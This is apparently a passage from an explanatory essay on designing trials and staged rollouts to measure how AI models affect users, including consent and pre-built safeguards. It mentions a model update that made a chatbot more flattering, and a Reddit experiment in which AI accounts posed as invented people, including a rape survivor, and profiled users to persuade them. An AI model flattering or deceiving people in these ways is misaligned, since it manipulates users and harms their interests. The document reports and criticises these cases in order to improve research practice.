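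Running trials every six months would also leave a gap between a model's release and its trial results. If a company released a model just after a trial began, the next trial would start six months later, and its laboratory work would take another eight weeks. The average delay would be about five months, plus the time for analysis.

In a footnote, Righetti suggests a continuous trial for periods when decision-makers need constant evidence. New participants would keep joining, and researchers would test new models as they came out. Suppose 20 people joined each week and half got the newest model. If a newer model came out every ten weeks, each model would have 100 users and 100 people for comparison, enough for the 10-point rule if AI made no difference. The result would arrive about 18 weeks after release, when the last participants finished.

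The laboratory would need room for 160 people at once, slightly more than took part in the whole Boston trial. The researchers would also have to compare each model only with control participants who joined in the same weeks. Otherwise, improvements in search engines or the teaching materials could look like an effect of the model. A continuous trial would be most practical for tasks on a computer, which need no laboratory.

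### Rollouts as experiments

Companies often release a product to some users before others. A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a missed opportunity, because comparing early and late users takes few resources. The two groups may be similar enough for a fair comparison if server capacity determines who gets access first, but probably not if paying customers get it first. The company can avoid this problem by choosing the early users at random.

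With 50,000 people in each group, a company could detect a Cohen's d of 0.02, about a tenth of the effects in the three-week trial of flattery. But even a precise estimate can mislead if the company measures the wrong outcome. The sycophancy experiments showed that users can like a model that affects them badly. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT more flattering. The company said that small tests with users before the release had looked positive because people who tried the new version seemed to like it.

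A better test would measure what happens to users after they close the app. For example, a company could ask people who had discussed a quarrel, a week later, whether they had spoken to the other person. It would have to register that question as the main outcome, or product managers might give more weight to the number of messages users sent.

Randomized rollouts are suited to studying common, reversible effects on ordinary users, such as changes in trust or in time spent with an AI. They are a poor way to study weapons risks, because almost nobody in either group would attempt an attack, and the company would be exposing the public to the danger it was trying to measure.

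### Consent and the Reddit experiment

A University of Zurich experiment shows how research on real users can go wrong. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers used AI models to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions, to measure how persuasive AI is in a real debate. The forum's members had not agreed to take part and did not know they were arguing with AI.

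Some of the comments were written as if by invented people, including a rape survivor and a counselor for abuse victims. For some replies, the researchers used a model to guess the user's age, gender and politics from earlier posts. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI content. The researchers told the moderators only after the experiment had ended, and the moderators made it public in April 2025.

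The university's ethics committee had reviewed the project and advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules, but its advice was not binding. After the complaints, the university issued a warning to the lead researcher. The experiment had deceived people, and because the team then agreed not to publish its results, other researchers could not use the evidence.

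The researchers argued that the experiment would not have worked if people had known about it. That is partly true, since someone who knows that a comment comes from AI may respond differently. But the researchers could have asked for volunteers, told them that they might meet AI accounts during the next month, and told them afterwards which accounts were AI. The volunteers might have been more suspicious than ordinary users, which would have made the result somewhat less realistic. Even with volunteers, the invented trauma would have been hard to justify.

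Most people accept that an AI company compares two versions of a menu without asking them. A company that deliberately makes a chatbot more flattering for half its users, to see whether they neglect their friends, is doing something closer to medical research. It should ask participants for specific consent rather than rely on terms of service that few people read. It should also exclude people in crisis and have an independent committee with the power to stop the study.

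Asking for consent changes who takes part, and the volunteers may be less vulnerable than the users a company is most worried about. The company can check how different the two groups are by comparing their age and past use. Giving a safer version to randomly chosen users first raises fewer objections, because nobody gets a worse product than they would otherwise have had.

### Safeguards before results

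Righetti thinks companies should build their safeguards before a trial shows they need them. The filters that block dangerous biology questions probably took teams of engineers months to develop. A company that waits for an alarming result may have to delay a release or use untested filters. Filters that have been in use for a while also block fewer legitimate scientists, because customers have reported the mistakes.

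Anthropic says it can't be sure whether its recent models can help people with basic training make known biological weapons, but it treats them as if they can and applies the corresponding safeguards. This makes the decision less dependent on a small trial. It also weakens the company's incentive to find out how much its models help, and Anthropic says it may spend less time on the question once the safeguards are in place. Trials would still help the company decide how strong the safeguards need to be and whether it could relax them for biologists.

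The six-monthly plan depends on companies being able to act on a late result. A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten its filters after a bad result, and Righetti thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. But once a company has published a model's weights, it can't take them back, and users can remove the safeguards, so it needs the evidence before publication. It could offer the model through its own servers during the trial and publish the weights only if the result meets the registered rule. Competitors who skip the trial would release their weights sooner, so a company would probably need a legal requirement, or an agreement with the others, to keep to this plan.
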